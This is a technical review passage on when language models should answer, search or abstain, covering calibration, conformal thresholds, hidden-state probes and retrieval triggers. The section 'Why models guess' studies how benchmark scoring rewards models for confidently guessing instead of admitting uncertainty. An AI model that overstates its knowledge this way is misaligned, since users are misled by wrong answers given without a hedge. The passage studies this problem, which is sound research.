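| Chance of being right unaided (p) | Best action if q = 0.75 | Best action if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.6 | Search | Answer |
| 0.3 | Search | Abstain |

### What a search would add

A trigger that compares p with one fixed threshold treats q as the same for every question. A model might have a 10% chance of naming the first Danish translator of *Pride and Prejudice* and a 10% chance of naming the street where a private citizen grew up. A library catalogue probably lists the translator, while the web may have no record of the street. Even a perfect estimate of p would give both questions the same score, although only the translator question is worth a search.

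Sometimes q is even lower than p, as when irrelevant documents mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them.

The value of searching also depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On SQuAD, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 17.6% correct without retrieval and 31.2% with it, which is a clear gain if errors carry no penalty. If L = 1, answering every question unaided scores −0.65 points per question, and searching every time scores −0.38 before any deduction for the searches. A system that always abstained would score higher than either.

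A system can also abstain after a search. Suppose the retrieved documents help with half the questions, raising the chance of a correct answer to 0.9, and mislead the model on the rest, lowering it to 0.1, so that q averages 0.5. If the system always answers after searching, a search is worth −0.1 points, as before. If the system can use a second confidence reading to distinguish the two cases, it can answer the questions where the documents helped and abstain on the rest. The search is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 points.

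A trigger therefore needs to estimate what a search would add, as well as what the model doesn't know. A developer could run the model on each training question with and without documents, label whether the documents corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, and train a second probe to predict those labels. This requires one search per training question, and the labels are specific to the search engine that supplied the documents.

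### Thresholds and calibration

The decision rule requires p to be a probability, so a probe's raw scores usually need rescaling first, for example by Platt scaling. Alternatively, one can try many thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that gives the most points for the chosen L and c.

In Moon's experiment, rescaling the confidence scores turned a large loss into a small gain. The signal was P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct when asked about it in a fresh chat. Moon tested it on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to L = 3. With the raw scores, the system averaged −0.89 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining. Rescaling the scores with 100 labelled questions raised the average to −0.04, 200 questions gave +0.02, and all 2,540 gave +0.04. The final gain was small because the system could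 identify few answers with at least a 75% chance of being right.

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage) as the confidence threshold falls. Each point shows the result of a threshold the system could use. With a useful score, the curve starts low and rises as the system accepts less certain answers. If a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, a perfect confidence score would keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage, while a useless one would give a risk of about 40% throughout.

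Suppose a real score falls between the two, with three possible thresholds:

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Points if L = 0 | Points if L = 1 | Points if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 42 | 34 | −30 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −300 |

A different row is best for each value of L. The curve alone can't determine the best threshold, because it doesn't show how harmful errors are. A common mistake is to lower the threshold until the average accuracy of the answers falls to L/(1 + L). The rule applies to each answer separately, and accepted answers that average 84% accuracy can include a group that is mostly wrong.

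*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) shows the same trade-off in recent commercial models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models answer a large share of the questions and make many errors. Those that make fewer errors do so partly by declining questions they could have answered correctly, and no model answers a large share with few errors.

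### Conformal guarantees

A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on past questions may not do so on future ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the limit holds for new questions on average, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses a small set of prompts with known answers to limit the rate of made-up answers while keeping abstentions to a minimum.

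The general method is conformal risk control. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains, the system abstains when its score is below a threshold λ, and the method picks λ to keep the error rate below a chosen limit α. In its simplest form, it takes the lowest λ for which

(w(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled questions and w(λ) is how many of them the system would answer wrongly with that threshold. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the system also answers the next question wrongly. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the system could give at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

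This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a 5% limit allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong. Users care more about the error rate among the answers they receive, which is harder to control because the number of answers also changes with the threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds on held-out questions to target this rate, but explicitly doesn't claim a conformal guarantee for it.

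Conformal guarantees rely on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same stream satisfy this condition, but it fails when users start asking about different things.

Suppose 90% of the labelled questions are about well-known subjects, where the system answers 2% wrongly, and 10% are about obscure ones, where it answers 32% wrongly. The overall rate of wrong answers is 5%, which is the limit. If users later ask about obscure subjects half the time, the rate rises to 17%, even though the model, probe and threshold haven't changed. The guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so even before the shift, someone who asked only about obscure subjects could expect wrong answers to 32% of their questions.

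Moon found a similar failure with a threshold that had no formal guarantee. Across 12 versions of four small open models, P(True) rescaled on TriviaQA was too high on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. With the threshold at 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had always abstained. Rescaling on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system abstain too often instead, which did less harm.

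One response is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this without assuming that questions come from a stable source, and its guarantee on the error rate holds even if an adversary chooses the feedback. Any excess over the chosen error limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions so far, so halving the excess takes about four times as many questions. The method needs feedback on whether answers were right, which many applications don't collect.

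### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

So far, p has stood for the chance of a correct answer. But some questions have no correct answer, and a low score can't distinguish these from questions the model gets wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) argues that a system needs separate scores for whether an answer is correct and whether the question is answerable.

Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but about as low for wrong answers as for answers to unanswerable questions. On a standardised scale, Gemma 2 2B's average confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions.

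A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt gave a different pattern. Its average answerability score was 0.90 for questions Gemma got right, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The labels might have caused this, since Wagner had trained the probe to put all answerable questions in one group. To check, Wagner retrained the probe without the questions Gemma had got wrong. The new probe still placed most of those questions on the answerable side and separated them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

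SelfAware makes the task look easier than it is, because its unanswerable questions are often philosophical and can be recognised by their wording. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit, some of which contain a false assumption. The table shows each signal's range of AUROCs across the five models for separating the questions with a false assumption from those without one.

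| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The question's wording alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, where wording is a poor guide, the probe did much worse than on SelfAware but still beat the other signals. At an AUROC of about 0.7, screening out most questions with false assumptions also means leaving many sound ones unanswered. When Wagner set a threshold meant to let through no more than 15% of questions with false assumptions, the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters could answer only about a quarter of the sound questions.

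The weak signal was still useful for deciding when to challenge a question. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones, and in one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When the system gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions with the lowest probe scores, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges. With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, however, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, a much smaller improvement. In many of the justified challenges, the model also explained the problem poorly.

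Wagner then built a system that answers only if both scores are high enough. It had to answer no more than 15% of the unanswerable questions and no more than half of those the model would get wrong. In the SelfAware test, Llama-3.1-8B could produce only 16 correct answers. The two-score system gave 12 of them (75%), a system that used answer confidence alone gave 5 (31%), and one that combined both signals into a single learned score gave 13. Having both signals seems to help, but the sample is too small to show whether two thresholds work better than one combined score. A developer who must report the two kinds of error separately has more reason to keep the scores separate.

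The decision rule can use both signals. If a is the chance that the question is answerable and r is the chance that the model answers an answerable question correctly, then the chance of a correct answer is p = a × r. A question with a = 0.4 and r = 1 has the same p as one with a = 1 and r = 0.4. In the first case, a search will probably fail, so the system should question the premise or ask for clarification. In the second, a search may well help.

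### Missing and conflicting knowledge

A model's confidence on answerable questions can also be low for different reasons. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. In their example, a model may have seen very little about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, and reasoning will not supply the name. It has probably seen a lot about Chelsea's coaches, but the training data links several names to the job. They suggest that the model could then list the candidates and work out which is the most recent.

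They propose retrieving documents for the first kind of question and letting the model reason longer on the second. Longer reasoning is then a fourth action in the decision rule, with its own penalty and chance of success. A single uncertainty score can't show whether retrieval or longer reasoning would do more to raise the chance of a correct answer.

Dey and colleagues would train two probes on hidden states from a single pass. The first would predict how often the fact occurs in the model's training data, with a low count indicating missing knowledge. The second would predict the entropy of the competing versions of the fact:

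H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of occurrences that support version i. If the training data named four coaches equally often, the entropy would be 2 bits. If it named one coach 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy would be 0.47 bits.

The Chelsea example shows a weakness in the proposal. Reasoning can pick the current coach only if the appointment is in the training data. If the club has changed coaches since the data was collected, the model has both conflicting and missing knowledge, and the second probe could choose the wrong remedy. Training the probes also requires counts from the model's training data, which most developers don't publish.

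The paper tests two existing uncertainty measures, rather than these probes, as triggers for retrieval. Its preliminary results come from Llama-2-7b-chat on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how evenly they are spread across the groups. Weighted entropy production rate is computed from the model's uncertainty at individual tokens. With semantic entropy as the trigger, accuracy was 5.9% higher than without retrieval and 3.3% higher than with constant retrieval. With the token-based measure, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%.

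Both triggers beat constant retrieval, which supports retrieving selectively. These gains don't show that hidden states can distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge, or that longer reasoning is the right response to conflict. Both measures also depend on text the model has generated, so the results don't show that a single pass over the question would be enough.

### How well models abstain unaided

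A trigger would be unnecessary if models reliably declined questions they couldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, concerns events after the model's training, depends on personal opinion, or lacks essential details. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

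The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. Two models trained for reasoning were 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than the ordinary chat models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

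These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem with reasoning training has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from several families with their chat versions and again found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the models answer both. If so, a trigger based on those states could catch some of the failures.

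Newer models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. They asked each question in two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer, and repeated both versions three times. When the correct answer was present, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, while OpenAI's newer Astra model abstained 63% of the time.

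Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, about 11 points each, and only these two were statistically significant. A model that recognised every wrong option would have gone from never abstaining to always abstaining. The increases may be small partly because the questions are difficult, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing. But this explanation makes the result worse for the models that almost never abstain, because it would mean they were choosing an option without knowing which was right.

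Other recent tests also found large differences between models. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from questions in six benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 11 models, but it answered 17% to 54% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the benchmark. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100%. General ability is a poor guide to which models will do well. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the older Llama 3.1 405B scored better on factual reliability than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more capable overall.

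A model's ordinary wording also doesn't show which answers to distrust. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but using the presence of a hedge to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Why models guess

This may be partly because developers train and compare models on tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the decision rule with L = 0, so the threshold for answering is also 0. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring it does better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of scoring.

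Changing L changes which model looks best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored 2024 results on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the factual test mentioned above. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy of eight models, answering 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. With L = 1, all eight models scored worse than a system that always abstained would have, and GPT-4o dropped to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly.

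We can show by arithmetic that these scores reward guessing. There is some evidence that they also cause models to guess, though this is harder to establish. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, then worsened after the third, which rewarded the model for correct answers on mathematics and other tasks with checkable results.

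Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include a threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The paper lists 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.

Stating the threshold doesn't ensure that a model applies it. A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests four frontier models. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

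The 12 small model versions in Moon's own study barely responded to the threshold. They abstained slightly less when it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but with that line, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold had little effect on their choice. This favours a system that reads a confidence score and applies the threshold itself. It will at least answer fewer questions when the threshold rises, though it still needs a good score to choose the right ones to answer.

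Developers can also change what they reward in training. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model state a confidence s with each answer. The reward was 2s − s² if the answer was correct and −s² if it was wrong. A model with a chance p of being right receives 2ps − s² on average, which is highest when s = p. If p is 0.3, overstating it as 0.9 lowers the average reward from 0.09 to −0.27. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

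Moon had less success with a different method, training models to reproduce a calibrated confidence score computed beforehand. Two of the three trained copies of OLMo 3 gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer. This reduced overconfidence, but scores that similar are of little use to a trigger that has to rank answers. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where answering only when the stated confidence was above a threshold scored more points than always abstaining.

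## Retrieval triggered by internal states

If a system applies the threshold itself, its designers still have to choose when it reads the model's internal states. Reading them later wastes more computation when it leads to a search, because the retrieved documents usually go before the question, so the model has to process the question again and write a new answer.

### Before the first word

In *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024) average the hidden states of the model's first layer over all the tokens of the question. They pass the average to a small neural network, which outputs 1 for "search" or 0 for "answer directly", so there is no separate threshold to set.

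The model answers each training question with and without documents. The label is 1 if the documents improved the answer and 0 otherwise, including when both answers are wrong. The network therefore learns to predict whether a search would improve the answer.

With Llama 2 7B on PopQA, accuracy was 24.6% without retrieval, 29.6% with constant retrieval and 33.1% with this trigger, which searched for 58% of the questions. The trigger helped much less on TriviaQA, where it searched for 92% of the questions and scored 62.7%, against 62.3% for constant retrieval. A perfect trigger would have scored 68.6% while searching for 53%.

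Reading the first layer took 0.04 seconds per question, while asking the model whether it needed to search took 0.39 seconds. If the decision is to search, the system can also stop at that layer and avoid running the other 31 on the question without retrieved text. This saves no computation when the model answers directly, because it then needs all the layers.

The first layer was enough, which is surprising because probes for correctness did badly on early layers. The reason may be that PopQA asks about particular people, places and works, many of them little known. Huang and colleagues show that the hidden states separate questions about common names from those about rare ones early on. The trigger may mostly measure how famous the subject is, which a program could also estimate without the model.

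Unified Active Retrieval (2024) trains separate classifiers on the model's hidden states to detect reasons to search other than fame and confidence, including a user's explicit request to look something up and a question whose answer changes over time. If Chelsea has changed coaches since the model was trained, the model may confidently give the old name, and a classifier for changing facts could catch this where a confidence probe would not. MeCo (2025) uses a signal from the model's internal states to decide when to call external tools in general, such as a calculator.

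### A draft of twenty tokens

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *TARG*, have the model write the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents, then search if those tokens look uncertain. TARG reads token probabilities, so it needs no probe and no training. Of the three scores they tried, they recommend one based on the model's two most probable tokens at each step:

U = (1/k) Σₜ exp(−gₜ/β)

Here k is the length of the draft, gₜ is the gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens at step t, and β is a constant set to 1. With that setting, each term is the second token's probability divided by the first's. For example, the term is 0.125 if the model gives "Jane" a probability of 0.8 and "Austen" 0.1, and 1 if it gives two names 0.4 each. The system searches when the average of these terms exceeds a threshold τ.

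The paper wrongly claims that thresholding U always gives the same decisions as thresholding the average gap. A two-token draft with gaps of 0 and 10 has an average gap of 5 and a U of 0.50, while one with gaps of 2 and 2 has an average gap of 2 and a U of 0.14. The first draft therefore looks more certain than the second by average gap but less certain by U. U is probably the better choice for factual questions, because a single wrong token can make a name wrong.

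A developer can set τ from a budget. To search for 20% of questions, one runs the drafts on a development set and picks the score that 20% of them exceed. The expected number of tokens per question is then

k + (1 − π)A₀ + π(D + A₁)

where π is the share of questions that go to search, D is the length of the documents, and A₀ and A₁ are the lengths of the answers without and with them. With a 20-token draft, 50-token answers, 1,000 tokens of documents and a search for one question in ten, this comes to 170 tokens. Constant retrieval would use 1,050.

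Some of TARG's accuracy gains are too large to be due to the trigger alone. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 80.8% without retrieval and 83.8% with TARG, which searched for 0.1% of the questions. Those searches can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the rest of the gain must come from some other difference between the two runs. The gain on Natural Questions is also too large, because accuracy rose by 3.8 points when TARG searched for 0.8% of the questions.

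The PopQA results are at least possible. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.6% with searches for 11% of the questions, though Wang, Wei and Ling picked the threshold from a sweep. With their search engine, searching for every question lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA by 13 points, so almost any rule that avoided searching would have looked good by comparison.

### The spread of twenty answers

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden states across 20 sampled continuations of the same prompt. For each continuation, the system saves the middle layer's hidden state at the final, end-of-text token. This state can reflect both the question and everything the model wrote. Two answers that mean the same thing should have similar vectors even if their wording differs.

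The score is the determinant of a regularised Gram matrix, a measure that Yao and colleagues take from INSIDE, an earlier method for detecting made-up answers. In its basic form it is

U = det(G + αI), with Gᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ

The Gram matrix G is a 20-by-20 table of the dot products of every pair of hidden states. I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero when some hidden states coincide. The determinant measures how much space the hidden states span, so it is small when they all point the same way and large when they spread out.

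For example, for two vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the determinant is 1.001² − s² when α is 0.001. It is 0.002 if the vectors are identical, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1.002 if they are perpendicular.

SeaKR searches when the score U is above a threshold δ. It builds the query from a draft with the improbable tokens removed. It then measures U again with each of three retrieved passages in the prompt and keeps the passage that gives the lowest value. On questions that need several facts, it also produces the final answer in two ways and keeps the answer with the lower U.

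With Llama 2 7B, SeaKR achieved an F1 score (word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) of 36.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), whose questions combine facts from several articles. The best competing method scored 30.0. But Yao and colleagues found that using uncertainty to choose passages and answers contributed more than using it to decide when to search, so this result is only weak evidence for the trigger.

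Choosing passages this way can also favor incorrect ones. A passage that clearly names the wrong translator could make all 20 answers agree, and SeaKR would then select it over a correct passage that was harder for the model to use.

### Probing-RAG, step by step

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing-RAG*, train probes that judge whether the model needs documents. The probes are tiny, at 5 megabytes in total, but they read hidden states from an answer that the model has already written. Probing-RAG is therefore a draft-based trigger and can't be used before generation. It runs as follows:

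1. The model writes a short rationale and an answer from the question alone.
2. At every second layer from the sixth onwards, the system averages the hidden states over all the tokens of the rationale and the answer, then normalises the average.
3. A small network at each of these layers turns its average into two numbers, one in favour of searching and one in favour of stopping. The system adds up each kind across the layers.
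4. If the search total plus a constant θ is greater than the stop total, the system searches, with the question, rationale and answer as the query. Otherwise it returns the answer.
5. After a search, the model writes a new rationale and answer using the documents, and the system goes back to step 2. It stops when the probes favour stopping or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Suppose the search total for the question about the Danish translator is 1.3 and the stop total is 1.6. The system returns its first answer if θ is 0 and searches if θ is 0.5.

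Each training question gives two examples, one answered without documents and one with them, and each is labeled by whether the answer was correct. The probes can therefore also estimate whether an answer written after a search is correct. The decision rule can use that estimate as its second confidence reading when deciding whether to abstain. Probing-RAG uses it only to decide whether to search again.

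Baek and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small 18-layer Google model, and 26,060 training examples from three datasets. They tested the system on 500 questions from each of those datasets and each of two others. Average accuracy was 35.77%, compared with 29.18% with no retrieval and 27.42% with one search for every question. The system answered 57.46% of the questions without searching and made about 0.8 searches per question. With only 1,000 training examples, accuracy was 34.49%.

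An answer counts as accurate here if it contains the correct text anywhere, which favours longer answers. When the answer had to match exactly, Probing-RAG scored 22.8% and DRAGIN, which tends to write short answers, scored 22.4%. DRAGIN made nearly seven times as many searches, so Probing-RAG's reduction in searches is clearer than its gain in accuracy.

The probes let the model answer 57.46% of the questions without a search, but at least 38% of those answers were wrong. The system answered only 35.77% of all questions correctly, so even if every correct answer had come without a search, only 62% of the answers that the probes let through would be correct. If the drafts were no more accurate than the system without retrieval, at least 49% of the answers let through were wrong. The 57.46% therefore doesn't support Baek and colleagues' claim that the model could answer most questions from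 its own knowledge.

The probes did better at preserving correct answers. On questions that the model got right without documents, Probing-RAG was still right 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 85% for a system that always searched once. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping answers that were already correct, although the probes also kept many wrong ones.

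### During the answer

A long answer may need a search at only one point, so FLARE checks token probabilities one sentence at a time. If a sentence contains an improbable token, FLARE runs a search and has the model rewrite that sentence. DRAGIN also looks for improbable tokens but ignores common function words. It writes its search query using attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones.

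CtrlA, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), replaces token probabilities with a direction in the hidden states. To find this direction, they gave the model short statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be a confident person and one to pretend to be an unconfident person. For each layer, they computed the main direction in which the hidden states differed between the two instructions. This takes less than a minute.

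While the model writes, the system computes a score for each token i:

mᵢ = (1/L) Σₗ rᵢₗ · vₗ

where L is the number of layers, rᵢₗ is the token's hidden state at layer l, and vₗ is the confidence direction for that layer. It rescales the score against those of earlier tokens and subtracts a threshold τ. A negative result counts as a lack of confidence. The system considers only tokens that add new information, which excludes function words and anything already in the question or the earlier text. If any of the remaining tokens in a passage scores below zero, it searches.

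The system can form the search query by combining the original question with the new passage, leaving out the doubtful tokens. If the model has written "The first Danish translator was" followed by a doubtful name, the query omits the name. The model then rewrites the passage with the retrieved documents in its prompt and continues.

The dot products add almost no overhead. Most of the overhead comes from false alarms, since each one adds a search and makes the model write the passage again. A rule triggered by any single token produces many false alarms. If each of ten new tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of passages would start a needless search.

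CtrlA derives its confidence direction from how the model represents confident and unconfident speakers, without any labels for right and wrong answers. Because people can be confident and wrong, a model imitating them can be too. CtrlA also pushes the hidden states along an "honesty" direction as the model writes, which changes the answers, so comparing it with other retrieval systems doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

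| System | What it reads | When it searches | Work done before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-informed retrieval | First-layer average over the question | The classifier outputs 1 | One layer, on the question |
| TARG | Token probabilities in a draft | The average is above τ | Prefill and 20 tokens |
| SeaKR | Spread of hidden states at the end of sampled continuations | The determinant is above δ | 20 sampled continuations |
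| Probing-RAG | Average hidden states over a rationale and answer | The search total plus θ beats the stop total | A full rationale and answer |
| FLARE | Token probabilities in the next sentence | Any token is below the threshold | The text so far and one sentence |
| CtrlA | Hidden states of each new token at all layers | Any informative token scores below zero | The text so far and one passage |

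### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

The papers introducing these systems used different models, prompts and search engines in their tests, so their results are hard to compare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran 35 methods with Llama-3.1-8B on the same six datasets. Eight were published retrieval systems and 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the model's token probabilities. This entropy is either averaged over the answer ("mean") or taken from the most uncertain token ("max").

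TriviaQA is a good test of a retrieval trigger because retrieving for every question lowered accuracy there from 63.6% to 61.0%. The table compares TriviaQA with 2Wiki.

| Method | TriviaQA: AUROC | Searches | Model calls | 2Wiki: AUROC | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaKR | 0.78 | 1.00 | 14.6 | 0.37 | 2.44 | 12.3 |
| FLARE | 0.57 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 2.85 | 3.9 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52 | 2.06 | 4.1 | 0.46 | 2.92 | 5.8 |
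| Mean entropy | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Max entropy | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

SeaKR ranked the TriviaQA questions better than any other method in the comparison, but it searched for every question in that dataset and in the other two datasets whose questions need a single fact.

Even when uncertainty scores rank questions well, a badly placed threshold can trigger unnecessary searches or miss necessary ones, as with Ministral 8B's trivia threshold on the city questions. Suppose four questions have uncertainty scores of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the model can answer only the first two. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. A threshold of 7 would trigger searches for only the two questions the model can't answer. A threshold of 4 would trigger searches for all four, the same result as always searching without measuring uncertainty.

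Another figure from the benchmark fits this explanation. When SeaKR's decisions were treated as predictions of whether the model knew the answer, they were right for 36% of the TriviaQA questions. A system that marked every question as unknown would get the same score, because the model had answered 36% of the questions wrongly.

SeaKR's threshold, δ, was probably set for a different model. Yao and colleagues chose it using Llama 2 and a sample from Natural Questions, then kept it for their other datasets. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept each published system's original settings when they moved it to Llama 3.1. SeaKR's score is a determinant whose size depends on the size of the model's hidden states, so a threshold that suits one model may lie below every score from another. Resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled questions, or even with TARG's method of setting a search budget,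 might have made SeaKR's signal useful.

The entropy methods had an advantage in this benchmark because Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset's scores to decide when to retrieve, and reported the one that performed best. The benchmark therefore partly compares thresholds fitted to Llama 3.1 with thresholds that weren't. When they trained an uncertainty method on one dataset and used it on another, it tended to retrieve more often, although accuracy usually fell by less than 4%.

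On 2Wiki, SeaKR's AUROC was 0.37, which means that it tended to give higher uncertainty to questions the model could answer than to those it couldn't. Changing the threshold can't correct this reversed ranking. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may contain little information about a model's knowledge of complex questions, but that would explain an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.37.

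The entropy methods used at most two model calls per question and matched or slightly beat constant retrieval on most datasets. But on four of the six datasets, the five leading uncertainty methods ran a search for at least 90% of the questions. This was reasonable, since the model got 68% to 89% of those questions wrong without help, but the evidence for searching selectively therefore comes mainly from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, max entropy scored 65.0%, seven more correct answers out of 500 than the model gave without retrieval. It searched for only 22% of the questions, and this reduction in searches is much larger relative to the noise than the gain in accuracy.

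A system can also do well with a poor trigger. DRAGIN's AUROC was close to chance on all six datasets, yet it had the highest accuracy on 2Wiki, at 45.6%, compared with 37.8% for mean entropy. DRAGIN searched about three times per question, while the mean-entropy method searched at most once. On questions that need several facts, repeated searches with better queries seem to matter more than identifying which questions need a search.

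### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a gap in its knowledge may appear only halfway through. For example, if asked who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell, the model might easily recall the year but be unsure about the film. A reading of its internal states at the end of the question would have to predict that gap, and such readings became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer.

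*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to search after each reasoning step. A small classifier finds the boundaries between steps, which average 127 tokens in length. At each boundary, the system combines three signals. It asks the model for its confidence from 0 to 100, checks how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and, for important steps, samples three continuations to see whether they agree. A trained policy then decides whether to search.

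None of these signals uses hidden states, because the method has to work with commercial models that return only text. If a service doesn't allow a confidence question in the middle of the reasoning, a small network estimates the model's confidence from the wording of the latest step. This estimate is less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.83 for confidence stated by open models.

With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the system scored an F1 of 71.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts, and made an average of 1.8 searches per question. Searching once before the reasoning gave an F1 of 59.4, and searching after every sentence gave 65.4 with 3.4 searches per question. When Guo, Wu and Yiu replaced the uncertainty score with random numbers but kept the average at 1.8 searches, F1 fell to 62.7. Because both versions searched equally often, this is some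 of the better evidence that the timing of searches matters.

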